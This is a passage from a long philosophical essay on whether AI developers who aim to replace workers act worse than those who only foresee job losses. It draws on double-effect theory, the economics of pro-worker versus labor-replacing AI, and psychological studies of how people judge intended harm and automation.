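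Wedgwood also objects that Scanlon conflates intention with motivation, which includes desires, emotions and wishes as well. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's example of two bombers helps separate them. One is a terror bomber who kills civilians to end the war and save lives overall, ignoring the money she will earn from the raid. The other bombs a munitions factory only for the money and cares nothing about the civilians nearby. The second pilot reasons worse, yet most people would permit his raid and not hers. If people condemned terror bombing only because they confused a bad act with bad reasoning, we would expect them to condemn his raid more.

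In a similar case, one developer wants to free people from drudgery and gives her profits away. Another sells a drug-discovery agent to get rich and has never thought about the clerks it will replace. He is plainly less admirable, but a defender of double effect will still say that her project needs more justification than his. That claim may be wrong, but it doesn't confuse a project's justification with its developer's character.

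Sometimes the intention is part of what the act is. Moschella (2023), in *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, relies on Aquinas's view that what a person intends determines what kind of moral act he performs. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, imagines that I tell your friends, in front of you and only to humiliate you, that the judges threw you out of a talent contest in the first round. What I say is true, and your friends would have found out anyway. Lillehammer thinks that calling this deliberate humiliation is enough to explain why it is wrong. He adds that aiming at harm for its own sake is harder to excuse than using it as a means, and that Scanlon's arguments mostly concern harm as a means. A founder who automated claims work out of spite, to ruin the clerks who once turned down his own claim, might well be acting wrongly even if the software was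 useful. Hawthorn's founders do aim to end work for its own sake, but they think ending it is good for people, so they are not much like the spiteful founder.

### A good intention that someone could have had

Fitzpatrick has tried to keep double effect without making permissibility depend on what a particular person intends. As Frugé explains in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (2019), Fitzpatrick holds that a type of act is permissible if a worthy enough end justifies it and somebody could use it to pursue that end without intending anything illicit as a means. A pilot can act permissibly in bombing a munitions plant out of hatred for the children next door, because a good pilot could have flown the same mission for its military value. On this view, Hawthorn may release its agent, because a company could release that agent for Rowan's reasons.

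Frugé objects that if an act is permissible because somebody could do it with a good intention, it should also be impermissible because somebody could do it with a bad one. A pilot could raid the plant with either intention, so the two principles together make the raid both permissible and impermissible. Fitzpatrick can avoid this contradiction only by explaining why possible good intentions count and possible bad ones do not. Frugé doubts that he can, because the hateful pilot actually has the bad intention, so it is no more remote a possibility than the good one, and because a bad agent's reasons should count against an act if a good agent's reasons count in its favor.

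The mirror principle looks too strong, however. Someone could do almost anything for a wicked reason, even give blood or visit a sick friend, so the principle would forbid almost everything. That is a good reason to reject it while keeping Fitzpatrick's, since an act seems to need only one adequate justification, no matter how many bad reasons someone could have for doing it.

The drawback is that Fitzpatrick's version can no longer distinguish Hawthorn from Rowan. In practice it raises nearly the same question as Scanlon's approach, which is whether there is a good enough reason for the release that does not depend on harming anyone. The two might still disagree about Alder, because Scanlon could count her savings on wages as a benefit, but Fitzpatrick could not if ending the clerks' pay is an illicit means.

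### What an aim predicts

Critics of double effect accept that intention can matter. Markoč (2016) defends the view that intentions affect permissibility only indirectly. Lillehammer describes the indirect ways that Scanlon accepted in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the simplest being that intentions help predict what someone will do. Suppose the enemy moves its munitions factory out of town the night before the raid. The tactical bomber will follow the factory, while the terror bomber will still bomb the town. A commenter in the online discussion *intention and impermissibility* (2007) concluded that it is important to select people with the right intentions, even if only consequences matter.

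Hawthorn and Rowan would probably soon diverge. Say the agent completes 90 of every 100 files alone and passes ten to a person. Hawthorn's engineers will treat those ten as the most important fault to fix. Rowan's might leave those files to people for years while improving how the agent reads laboratory results. Hawthorn will want to buy recordings of office work as training data, starting with the most common occupations, while Rowan will want clinical trial records. Hawthorn will look for customers with large payrolls and may set its price by comparison with a salary. Rowan may offer hospitals and universities a discount.

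Speed is a poorer guide, because although Hawthorn's founders want work to end soon, Rowan's may be in a greater hurry. People with the disease die during every month of delay.

The two companies differ most when a less harmful option turns up. Suppose that after a year both discover a version of the agent that would save 20,000 of the 50,000 jobs. It would cost $10 million to build and wouldn't delay the treatment. Hawthorn has a reason to refuse even if the new version is free, because keeping 20,000 people at work defeats its purpose. Rowan's purpose gives it no reason to refuse or accept, since the treatment arrives on the same day either way. Whether Rowan spends the $10 million depends on how much its founders care about the workers, which is separate from what they intend. If the new version would delay the treatment by six months, Rowan's good aim would give it a reason to refuse.

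So the aim of replacing workers predicts resistance to protecting them, but a good aim does not predict protection. Better evidence can also replace the aim as a guide to what a developer will do. If Hawthorn had signed a binding agreement with the unions about where it would sell the agent and how much notice workers would get, the workers would learn little from its founders' hopes. Thomson and Scanlon can accept this, because the intention matters only for the effects it makes likely. Hawthorn's intention justifies a regulator in watching its next release more closely, but it is a much weaker reason to ban the present one, which has the same effects as Rowan's.

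### Telling people that their work should end

An aim can also matter because of what it expresses. Scanlon uses "meaning" for the significance an act has, for the agent and for others, because of the agent's reasons for doing it. His clearest example of a meaning that wrongs people is racial discrimination. As Lillehammer reports, Scanlon thinks discrimination insults its victims by treating them as inferior or socially unacceptable. He considers it crucial that so many people share this attitude that its victims lose access to important goods and opportunities.

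A company may insult people by announcing that their work should end. Saying that nobody should have to process claims for a living criticizes the job, and many clerks would agree. The same remark about nursing or carpentry is harder to take as harmless for someone who has spent thirty years becoming good at it. She may hear that a skill she is proud of was only an expense to be cut once a cheaper supplier appeared. An advertisement that invites employers to get rid of their staff is worse, because the company is talking about the staff to somebody else as if they were not listening.

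Even so, the comparison with discrimination is weak in most cases. Hawthorn's founders want to replace everyone, including themselves, so they don't single out a group as inferior. One startup's slogan also takes few opportunities away from workers. The insult would become more serious if employers in general came to regard human staff as a defect to remove, and older or less educated workers then found that nobody would train them. Lillehammer objects that one discriminatory act can insult someone whether or not others share the attitude. He suggests that an official who demands your papers only because he enjoys his power wrongs you at least partly because of his motive.

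How a developer demonstrates its product can raise the same problem. Suppose it matches its agent against ten claims clerks on a live broadcast. If it wants to find out where the agent makes mistakes, the clerks may enjoy taking part. If it wants an audience to laugh at how slow people are, it wrongs the clerks, even if it pays them and runs the contest in the same way. That makes the contest wrong, but it does not follow that selling the agent is wrong.

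### Hiding the aim

A developer can avoid giving offense by keeping quiet, but that may be worse. Scanlon, in his paper with Dancy, describes a candidate who tells a close friend about his campaign strategy, unaware that she intends to run for the same post. He also describes a man who confides his troubles to a friend who finds them ludicrous and plans to put them in a comic novel. Even without lying, each friend does wrong by letting the other go on talking under a false impression. The unhappy man may have a complaint even if his friend never writes the novel.

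The same applies to a developer whose researchers sit with support staff for a month to learn how they work. If the staff talk freely because they think the company is building a tool for them, when it is building their replacement, the researchers should tell them. On Scanlon's reasoning, the staff have a complaint even if the product fails and nobody loses a job. A company can also mislead people about its motives. Lillehammer's example is a person who pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit. A developer does much the same if it professes to care about jobs to get a union's cooperation or a tax break from a city.

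In these cases the basic wrong is the deception, and the intention matters only because the developer hides it. Hiding the intention is therefore worse than being open about it when somebody is relying on the false impression. A stranger who has never dealt with the company or read its website has much less to complain about if its founders keep their intention to themselves.

Candor also has practical value. After Mechanize announced that it wanted to automate all work, students could take that into account when choosing a career, and critics could argue against it. But being open about a plan only removes the objection that it was hidden, and any objections to the plan itself remain.

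A promise can also make a company's intention matter. McMahan notes that even people who think intention is generally irrelevant would accept that it counts if someone has promised to act only with a certain intention. If Rowan raised $200 million from medical charities by promising to work only toward curing disease, it would wrong those donors by using its agent to end office work, even if patients did just as well.

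### Whose intention is the company's?

So far Hawthorn and Rowan have had founders who agree with one another. In a real company, a founder may dream of a world without jobs, while the investors want a return, an engineer has joined because the problems are interesting, and the customer only wants a smaller wage bill. There may be no hope that they all share.

Wedgwood distinguishes intention from motivation, and the founder's dream is a motive. It may influence the company no more than a surgeon's private dislike of her patient influences a well-run operation. The dream becomes part of what the company intends when it shapes the plan that people in the company carry out. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's decision-making procedures can give it reasons and intentions of its own, which need not be those of any one member. On this view, the plan that the board approved shows what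 the company intends.

A company can therefore intend something that nobody in it wants. Suppose Rowan's investors insist on $300 million in sales next year, and the only forecast that reaches this figure assumes that customers will stop paying 6,000 people. The founders approve the forecast to keep the research going, the investors want a return, and the sales staff want their bonuses. Each can sincerely say that replacing workers was never the aim, but it is now one of the company's means of reaching its sales target, even though the agent's code has not changed. The people who approved the forecast, knowing what it assumed, are in the same position as Alder.

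This also weakens Thomson's objection when a company is acting. Individuals may find their own motives mixed or unclear, and according to Lillehammer, Scanlon argues that people cannot simply choose what to regard as a reason. A board, however, can read its plan before it votes and can vote for a different one. It would make sense to tell Rowan's directors that they may sell the agent to laboratories but should not approve a budget that depends on 6,000 people losing their pay. Scanlon could reply that the objection is to what the budget will cause, since a sales team with that target will meet it. With companies, his view is often hard to distinguish from the one he rejects.

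Investors and engineers share in the plan to different degrees. An investor who bought a small stake through a pension fund may know nothing about the forecast, while one who demanded the forecast as a condition of the money helped make replacement a means. An engineer who repairs the agent's calendar function can say she merely foresees what customers will do. It is harder for a colleague to say this if his bonus depends on reducing the ten files in every hundred that still go to a person. He may have joined Rowan to cure a disease, and may still believe he spends all day working on that.

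## Could developers build AI that assists workers instead, or would replacement come anyway?

An engineer who joined Rowan to cure a disease could build tools for laboratory staff instead of working on the files that still go to a person. His employer could make a similar choice about the whole product. Proportionality requires keeping the expected harm small, so a developer is harder to defend if it passes over a less harmful design with much the same benefits. This applies to both Birch and Alder, but both have a better defense if no other design would have worked or if a rival would have built the same thing a month later.

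People looking for a less harmful design usually propose labor-assisting AI, which a worker uses while she keeps doing the job. Labor-replacing AI does the whole job, or a whole set of tasks, without her. Economists call it "steering" when governments or companies push innovation toward technologies that raise the demand for labor.

### A $95 machine and a $40 machine

When a machine takes over a worker's task, the displacement effect reduces demand for labor. The productivity effect increases it, because cheaper production leaves people with more to spend, and some of what they buy takes workers to make. According to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, demand for labor rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. In a 2019 article, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo also described a reinstatement effect,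 in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. They attributed the slower growth of American employment over three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Suppose a worker is paid $100 for a task that a machine can do for $95. Replacing her takes away $100 in wages and saves $5. If the machine can do the task for $40, she still loses $100, but the switch saves $60. Whoever receives the savings will spend them. If half of that spending becomes wages, the switch creates $2.50 of new pay elsewhere in the first case and $30 in the second.

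The people who build and run the machine also earn wages. If a tenth of the machine's price pays those wages, total wages come to $12 with the $95 machine and $34 with the $40 machine. If half of the price did, both totals would be $50, because more people would be employed to build and run the more expensive machine. The case against the $95 machine therefore depends on most of its price going to things like chips, electricity and profit, which is a reasonable assumption for software.

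A cheap machine can also help the people who do the rest of the job. Suppose the task is part of a $500 house survey, and people do the other $400 of the work. With the $40 machine, the price can fall to $440. Surveyors as a group then earn as much as before if customers order 25% more surveys, or about 2% more for each 1% off the price. With the $95 machine, the price falls only to $495, so a 1% price cut would have to lead customers to order 25% more surveys.

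Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines of the $95 kind "so-so technologies". In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkouts and airlines' automated phone menus as examples. They cut a firm's costs a little and displace staff, and hardly anyone else gains. A firm will still buy one, since $95 is less than $100. But the country is better off only if the worker can earn more than $95 elsewhere in the time the task took her. With the $40 machine, the threshold is $40.

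A developer may answer that it has to sell today's $95 machine to pay for the $40 version it will have in three years. This is a fairly good answer for AI, which has been getting cheaper and more capable quickly, but a poor one for phone menus, which callers have disliked for decades.

Some firms have a reason to buy a machine that makes the country poorer. Suppose a worker would do a task for $80, but her firm pays her $100 because it depends on what she knows. Economists call the extra $20 a rent. If a machine can do the task for $95, the firm saves $5 by buying it, but the worker loses $20 even if she immediately finds an $80 job. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports evidence that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn rents.

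### Designs that keep the worker

Acemoglu and his co-authors define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine several tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. The Automator uses a camera on a hard hat to give instructions so simple that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and completes her paperwork, but she still needs her training to use it. Both tools help keep planes flying cheaply, but with the Automator an airline no longer has to pay for a mechanic's expertise, even if it never dismisses anyone. If the Assistant would save the airline nearly as much, the Automator's developer should explain why it didn't build the Assistant instead.

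The Assistant may still hurt experienced mechanics, because it helps novices do work that only experienced mechanics could do before. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds and count only those that create new tasks as clearly good for workers. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980 much of the new work was for professionals, technicians and managers, while automation was taking jobs in factories and offices. New tasks can sustain total demand for labor without helping the people machines have replaced.

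The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a broader case for assistance in *The Turing Trap* (2022). In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human, and many engineers have since made imitating people their goal. Brynjolfsson warns that as machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. He also thinks imitation brings smaller benefits than it seems to. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every task of his time, the ancient Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no antibiotics. This is a good argument against machines that only copy existing work, but it is weaker against machines that could also invent antibiotics, the kind Mechanize's founders hope for.

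In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) argue that AI developers should consider how their systems affect workers, and compare job displacement to pollution. In their view, a developer should limit the disruption it causes to livelihoods even if it pays nothing for it, just as a company should cut its carbon emissions even if it pays nothing for them. Many economists would object that a lost wage, unlike pollution, is a saving for someone else. Klinova and Korinek argue that market prices don't reflect who gains and who loses.

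They offer developers seven questions: which workers the system will displace, what jobs it will create, whether lower prices will bring the company more customers, and how the system will affect suppliers, competitors, related businesses and wages. The answers for a customer service chatbot are discouraging. It displaces staff in places such as the United States, India and the Philippines, and it creates fewer jobs, mostly for graduates, because one chatbot company can serve many clients. Advertising a product as "augmenting" does not settle whether it will displace workers, as the drafting tool showed.

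Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone can predict how technologies will affect workers well enough to sort the good from the bad. A tool that helps less trained people do expert work makes experts less scarce, but so does universal education, which nobody calls bad for workers. His doubt is a good reason for governments to be wary of subsidizing technologies because they are labeled pro-worker. It is a weaker excuse for developers, because to sell a product they have usually predicted in some detail how customers will use it.

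Empowerment Companion, which a startup developed with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities, tells custodial workers how to remove a stain and checks the finished job. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools use much the same technology, and write that the difference "is intention rather than technology". But they cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the Companion as Amazon uses Flex. The developer's good intention does not bind those employers unless the developer writes limits on use into the contract.

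### The stream and the valley

If replacement is coming no matter what developers build, designing AI to assist workers may only postpone it. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not stop it.

Barnett and colleagues infer from the history of invention that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that somebody finds it soon after it becomes possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

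They then argue that societies can refuse a technology only if they have a good substitute for it. Americans could do without much of their nuclear power because other fuels generate electricity about as well. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. They think it is too early to tell whether human cloning is a real exception, since cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

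They think AI that assists workers will not be a good substitute for AI that does whole jobs, because a person using a tool can only work so fast. Someone with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect assistive AI to lead until machines are good enough to work alone. They concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate full automation, but they don't think governments can forgo it.

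### What the examples support

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable, but weaker evidence that the whole course of technology is fixed, because a list of inventions leaves out everything that nobody invented. Nor is it much evidence that people will use what they know. In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but built no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draft animals, though Drago answers that the Aztecs could have pushed wheelbarrows. Ancient Greeks made a device for astronomical calculation in the second century BC, and nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it spread slowly there, partly because written Chinese needs thousands of characters.

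A delay of several centuries matters to workers because it is much longer than anyone's career, even if, as a defender of inevitability can reply, wheels, complex machines and movable type all spread eventually.

Drago complains that the theory can't be proved wrong, since its defenders can say of any neglected technology that it offered no decisive advantage. That seems a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues do supply a test, which is whether people have a substitute that works about as well for nearly the same price. But by that test, their conclusion holds only for some machines. A worker who does a task for $100 is a close substitute for a machine that does it for $95, and a worker with a good assistant might be cheaper than either. People could probably refuse the $95 machine as easily as they refused nuclear power, but a machine that does the task for $40 would be much harder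 to refuse.

Governments have also changed which technology succeeds. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which for a long time cost more than fossil fuels. Subsidies supported it until producers had made enough of it to learn how to make it cheaply. He thinks AI that assists workers could follow a similar learning curve, because it has more potential customers than AI that replaces them, so its developers could improve it faster. That advantage may not last because, as Drago notes, people who have lost their incomes to automation are less able to buy tools to compete with it. Renewable energy also needed decades of support, and AI that assists workers may have much less time.

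Even nuclear weapons are a mixed example. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them, and treaties and alliances are part of the reason.

### From "it will happen" to "I may aim at it"

People who defend replacement as inevitable often fail to separate three claims: that it will happen, that their own part makes no difference, and that they may therefore aim at it. The first is plausible for work such as processing insurance claims, and a developer of software for that work does not need to show that replacement will happen in every job.

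Even if full automation is inevitable, it does not follow that working on it makes no difference. Barnett and colleagues do not claim that it follows, since they invite engineers to help bring full automation sooner. Drago compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start it. The comparison is a little unfair, because people can consistently try to hasten something they think is inevitable, but they cannot also say that their work makes no difference. Google's reported offer for Mechanize's technology and staff does not suggest that the staff were easy to replace, either. Drago says the field is short of talent, and reports that one researcher refused a billion-dollar offer from Meta. With so few people able to do the work, each person who refuses to do it makes more difference.

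In a crowded market, "someone else would build it" is closer to the truth. Suppose five firms bid for the contract to replace the retailer's 100 support staff, and the runner-up would deliver an equally good agent two months after Alder. By winning, Alder costs the staff two months' pay, about $667,000 in total, rather than the full $4 million they lose each year. She costs them more if the runner-up would have paid severance, and she may even have helped them if it would have given less notice. A developer who relies on this defense should therefore know who would build the agent instead and what they would do.

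It is also odd that all five firms can use the defense. Each can point to the other four, so the staff lose $4 million a year while no firm has to answer for more than a couple of months of that loss. Many people would conclude that something is wrong with counting only the difference each firm makes.

Even if a developer's part made no difference, it would not follow that the developer may aim at replacement. Everybody will die, but that does not permit an heir to hasten his uncle's death. Losing a job is far less serious, and inevitability does leave a developer with less to justify, because the developer adds less harm. But this helps Birch and Alder equally. If her plan needs a stronger justification than his because she makes the clerks' replacement her means, it still needs a stronger one when somebody else is about to replace them. Drago thinks people remain responsible for their choices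 whatever the incentives, and compares blaming the incentives to saying one was only following orders.

If replacement is inevitable because customers would soon abandon any AI designed to assist workers, nobody can fairly blame a developer for not building one. The developer could still give workers longer notice or make its customers pay severance.

### What haste costs

Even if replacement is certain, a developer that hastens it does additional harm because employers dismiss more workers. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and 8% of those remaining leave each year to retire or take other jobs. Employers use software to do their work instead of hiring replacements. If the software can do the whole job after ten years, employers dismiss the remaining 43,000 or so workers. If it can do the whole job after two years, they dismiss about 85,000, nearly twice as many.

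Delay has drawbacks too. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and people who die in the meantime would miss them. If the cures depended on replacing office workers, a two-year delay might do more harm than all the lost wages. Drago proposes powerful AI for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Such systems could speed up medicine without replacing claims staff. But income from automating offices may pay for some of the research.

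Barnett himself has given a reason for taking time. In a 2025 article that Drago quotes, he guessed there was about a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Mechanize has argued that redistribution would leave most people better off than they are now. But Barnett wrote that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case the technology might well be bad for them. Someone who expects most people to depend on redistribution has good reason to want it in place before their wages collapse.

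In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) modeled when it is worthwhile to steer technology in workers' favor. Steering does more good where the safety net is less efficient. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering grow at first, but beyond a certain point they shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering could therefore be right for the next ten years even if it is pointless in thirty, so a developer who is sure that AI will eventually replace workers may still be wrong about what to build now.

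### Assistants that learn the job

Barnett and colleagues may be right that assistance is only a stage on the way to replacement. Each time a mechanic corrects a repair the Assistant suggests, its developer could record an example of what a good mechanic does. After enough corrections, the airline may need only someone to carry out the repairs the Assistant chooses. A series of updates would then have turned the Assistant into the Automator without anyone deciding to build one.

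Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will often work better as a collaborator than alone, because a machine working alone has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that advises an expert does not. This is probably too reassuring, since firms adopted phone menus to save money even though the menus were far from flawless. AI models are also becoming more reliable, so an argument based on their mistakes gets weaker each year.

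Anthropic has published data on how people use its Claude models since early 2025. At first, 57% of use was collaborative, and in the other 43% Claude carried out the task directly, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later that year, Anthropic reported that people in countries with higher Claude use tend to automate less with it. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows that the collaborative share rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, both in the chat app and among developers who connect their own software to Claude. Better models did not push people toward handing over whole tasks during those months.

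Programming is a partial exception. It has been moving out of the chat app, and Claude Code, an agent that can carry out programming tasks itself, makes up a growing share of API use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The figures also measure how people work with Claude, not what happens to their colleagues. A programmer who collaborates with it all day may be doing work that used to take two people. The figures also predate the much more capable agents available by late 2026.

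Anthropic's January 2026 report found that Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks, although it could already do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gave the first results from a survey launched in April. According to a summary by Enterprise DNA (2026), about half of the roughly 9,700 Claude users who responded said that AI could already do at least half of their work tasks, and 35% expected it to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. Claude users are probably more impressed by AI than most workers are, and employers may keep workers whose tasks AI can do. But a developer who sells these users an assistant can hardly say that their replacement would be a surprise.

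Klinova and Korinek accept that AI may one day make all human labor redundant, and they hold that its developers would then have to find ways to share the gains other than through wages. The developer of an assistant could start smaller. While the retailer's staff are still correcting the assistant's drafts, the developer and the retailer could agree on what the staff will receive if the drafts stop needing correction.

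## Do people judge intended replacement more harshly?

Staff who correct an AI assistant's drafts might feel cheated if they learned that its developer had always meant to replace them. Whether that feeling would be justified is a philosophical question, but psychologists have studied for more than twenty years whether people judge a harm more severely when someone intended it. Most of their experiments are about pollution, runaway trolleys or layoffs at fictional companies, so applying the results to AI developers takes some guesswork.

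### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The program goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of those who read this story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the second story, the chairman is just as indifferent but the program helps the environment, and only 23% of readers said he had helped it intentionally.

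In the language of double effect, the chairman foresees both effects and intends neither. He acts for profit, and the program would have been just as profitable if it had not affected the environment. Birch's clerks are in the same position as the environment in the first story. If Birch told his board that he didn't care at all about the clerks, most people would probably say that he put them out of work intentionally.

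Knobe got a similar result with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of danger, 30% said he had done that intentionally. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise each man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame for the harm averaged 4.8, and praise for the help averaged 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional, and Knobe suggested that people may see harm as intentional because they are ready to blame someone for it.

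The result has held up well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, presented the chairman stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of these, 90.5% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, and 7.5% said that he had helped it intentionally. The gap was smaller among first-generation immigrants and members of religious communities. It was larger among managers, who were more likely than others to call the harm intentional, so resentment of bosses is unlikely to explain the result.

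It is less clear what the answers mean. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted Knobe's finding about how people talk but doubted that it revealed what people mean by intention. They suggested that answering "no" may sound like excusing the chairman, so people say "yes" to make sure he is blamed. Knobe defended his interpretation in a reply. The philosopher Michael Bratman allows that people sometimes bring about side effects intentionally without intending them. If he is right, the people in the park answered correctly, but they weren't accusing the chairman of aiming at the harm.

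This makes it hard to use public anger as evidence for the doctrine. Suppose a poll found that most people who condemn a developer also say that it set out to destroy jobs. They might condemn it because they think it had that aim, or they might have been appalled by the job losses first and come to describe them as the aim for that reason. The German data fit both accounts. People who thought the chairman had done the harm intentionally gave him an average of 5.3 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6. The 110 who thought he had done it unintentionally still blamed him a fair amount, with an average of 3.7. The two judgments go together, but the figures don't show which comes first.

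People may also blame the chairman for his contempt, since he hears about the harm, dismisses it and makes no attempt to reduce it. A developer who says job losses are only a side effect may get little credit for that distinction if he sounds as contemptuous.

### Trolleys and trapdoors

A better way to test the doctrine is to keep the harm the same and change only whether it is a means. Psychologists usually try to do this with trolley problems. In one story, a person turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In another, a person pushes a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Far more people accept the first than the second, which fits double effect. But the person touches the victim only in the second. To separate these two factors, researchers can have the man fall through a trapdoor when someone pulls a lever, so that his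 death is still a means but nobody touches him.

Feltz and May (2017), in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, combined 101 results from published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. People judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Feltz and May call the overall difference small, which is a little surprising given their figures. Where participants gave yes-or-no answers, the odds of a favorable judgment were about five times as high for the side effect. At that ratio, if 80% of people accepted a harm as a side effect, roughly 45% would accept it as a means.

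However, the size of the difference depended mainly on personal contact. Some experimenters had found no difference, especially when nobody in the story touched anybody. Developers usually have no physical contact with the clerks their software replaces, so if the trolley studies are any guide, the public's instinctive preference for Birch over Alder should be weak.

Ziano, Wang and colleagues found evidence slightly more favorable to defenders of double effect when they repeated a 2002 experiment by Royzman and Baron. They tested 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, and both groups judged actions that produced harm as a by-product to be more moral than actions that produced it directly. The preference is probably real, but nobody has shown that it is strong for harms like losing a salary.

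### A robot or another person

Some experiments do concern job loss. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, studied how people feel about workers being replaced by robots rather than by other people. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic design, in which a firm has to cut costs and can replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Some participants judged this as observers, and others imagined they were about to lose their own jobs.

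In *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019), 67% of observers preferred that other people, rather than robots, take over workers' jobs. When participants imagined losing their own job, only 40% preferred a human successor. They saw replacement by a robot as a greater threat to their economic future but a smaller threat to their self-worth, because people don't feel outclassed as people by a machine the way they might by a colleague.

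The observers may have chosen the human replacements because that leaves more people employed, rather than because they object to replacing people with machines as such. If a firm swaps 100 employees for 100 others, 100 people still have work there, whereas if it brings in robots, nobody does. An observer who cares only about how many people have jobs would make the same choice without having any view about the firm's aim. In both versions the firm's aim is to cut costs, so the experiment can't show whether a different aim would have mattered.

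The person who loses a job isn't much comforted by the thought that somebody else will get it. Because observers and the people affected react differently, a campaigner who speaks for workers may be angrier about the machine than the workers are, while the workers worry more about their income.

### Jobs that people will hand over

In a survey from October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. They collected 23,570 ratings, according to their abstract, which is reprinted in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the score of any one job.

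Participants rated each occupation first with AI as it was then, and again after imagining AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. About 12% remained off-limits however good the AI was, because people found automating them morally repugnant. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86. Switchboard operators scored 2.52 and file clerks 2.17, the lowest figure listed.

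These answers do not suggest that Americans object to replacement in general. For most jobs, they cared whether the machine would do the work well. Support rose when they were told that it was better and cheaper, even though employers are more likely to replace people with such a machine. If people thought it wrong to aim at replacing a file clerk, a better machine should not have changed their minds much.

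People's objections had more to do with the job than with anyone's intention. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists clerks among the occupations that people are willing to automate, but gives fraud examiners as an example of an occupation where people reject AI even though it may be capable of the work. The public might therefore be more comfortable with Alder's claims software than with Birch's fraud software, although only Alder sets out to replace anyone.

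People do prefer that AI assist workers rather than replace them when that is possible. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), which reposts an article about the study, reports 94% support for assisting workers with current AI and nearly 96% for doing so with more advanced AI. But Friis and Riley did not ask people about their own occupations, and Riley expects that people may be less comfortable once replacement is no longer hypothetical.

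### What makes a layoff seem fair

The research that comes closest to testing the effect of the employer's reasons is much older. For *When Are Layoffs Acceptable?*, Charness and Levine telephoned people in Vancouver, Toronto and Silicon Valley in 1997 and 1998, described various layoffs to them, and asked them to rate each one from 0 (very unfair) to 3 (completely fair).

Layoffs after a company introduced new technology averaged 1.57 in Canada and 1.71 in Silicon Valley. Layoffs after a fall in demand scored about the same, at 1.71 and 1.58. Charness and Levine had expected people to judge the technology layoffs more harshly, because the company could better afford to keep everyone. They suggest that respondents may have assumed the company had to adopt the technology to stay in business.

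Layoffs did score lower when employees' own suggestions had made them possible, at 1.37 and 1.39. Charness and Levine think people were reacting to a company that punished its staff for helping it. This fits the view that replacing people with an AI agent trained on their work is especially hard to justify. But the company in the story does not set out to exploit anyone's ideas, so respondents may have been thinking about ingratitude more than intention.

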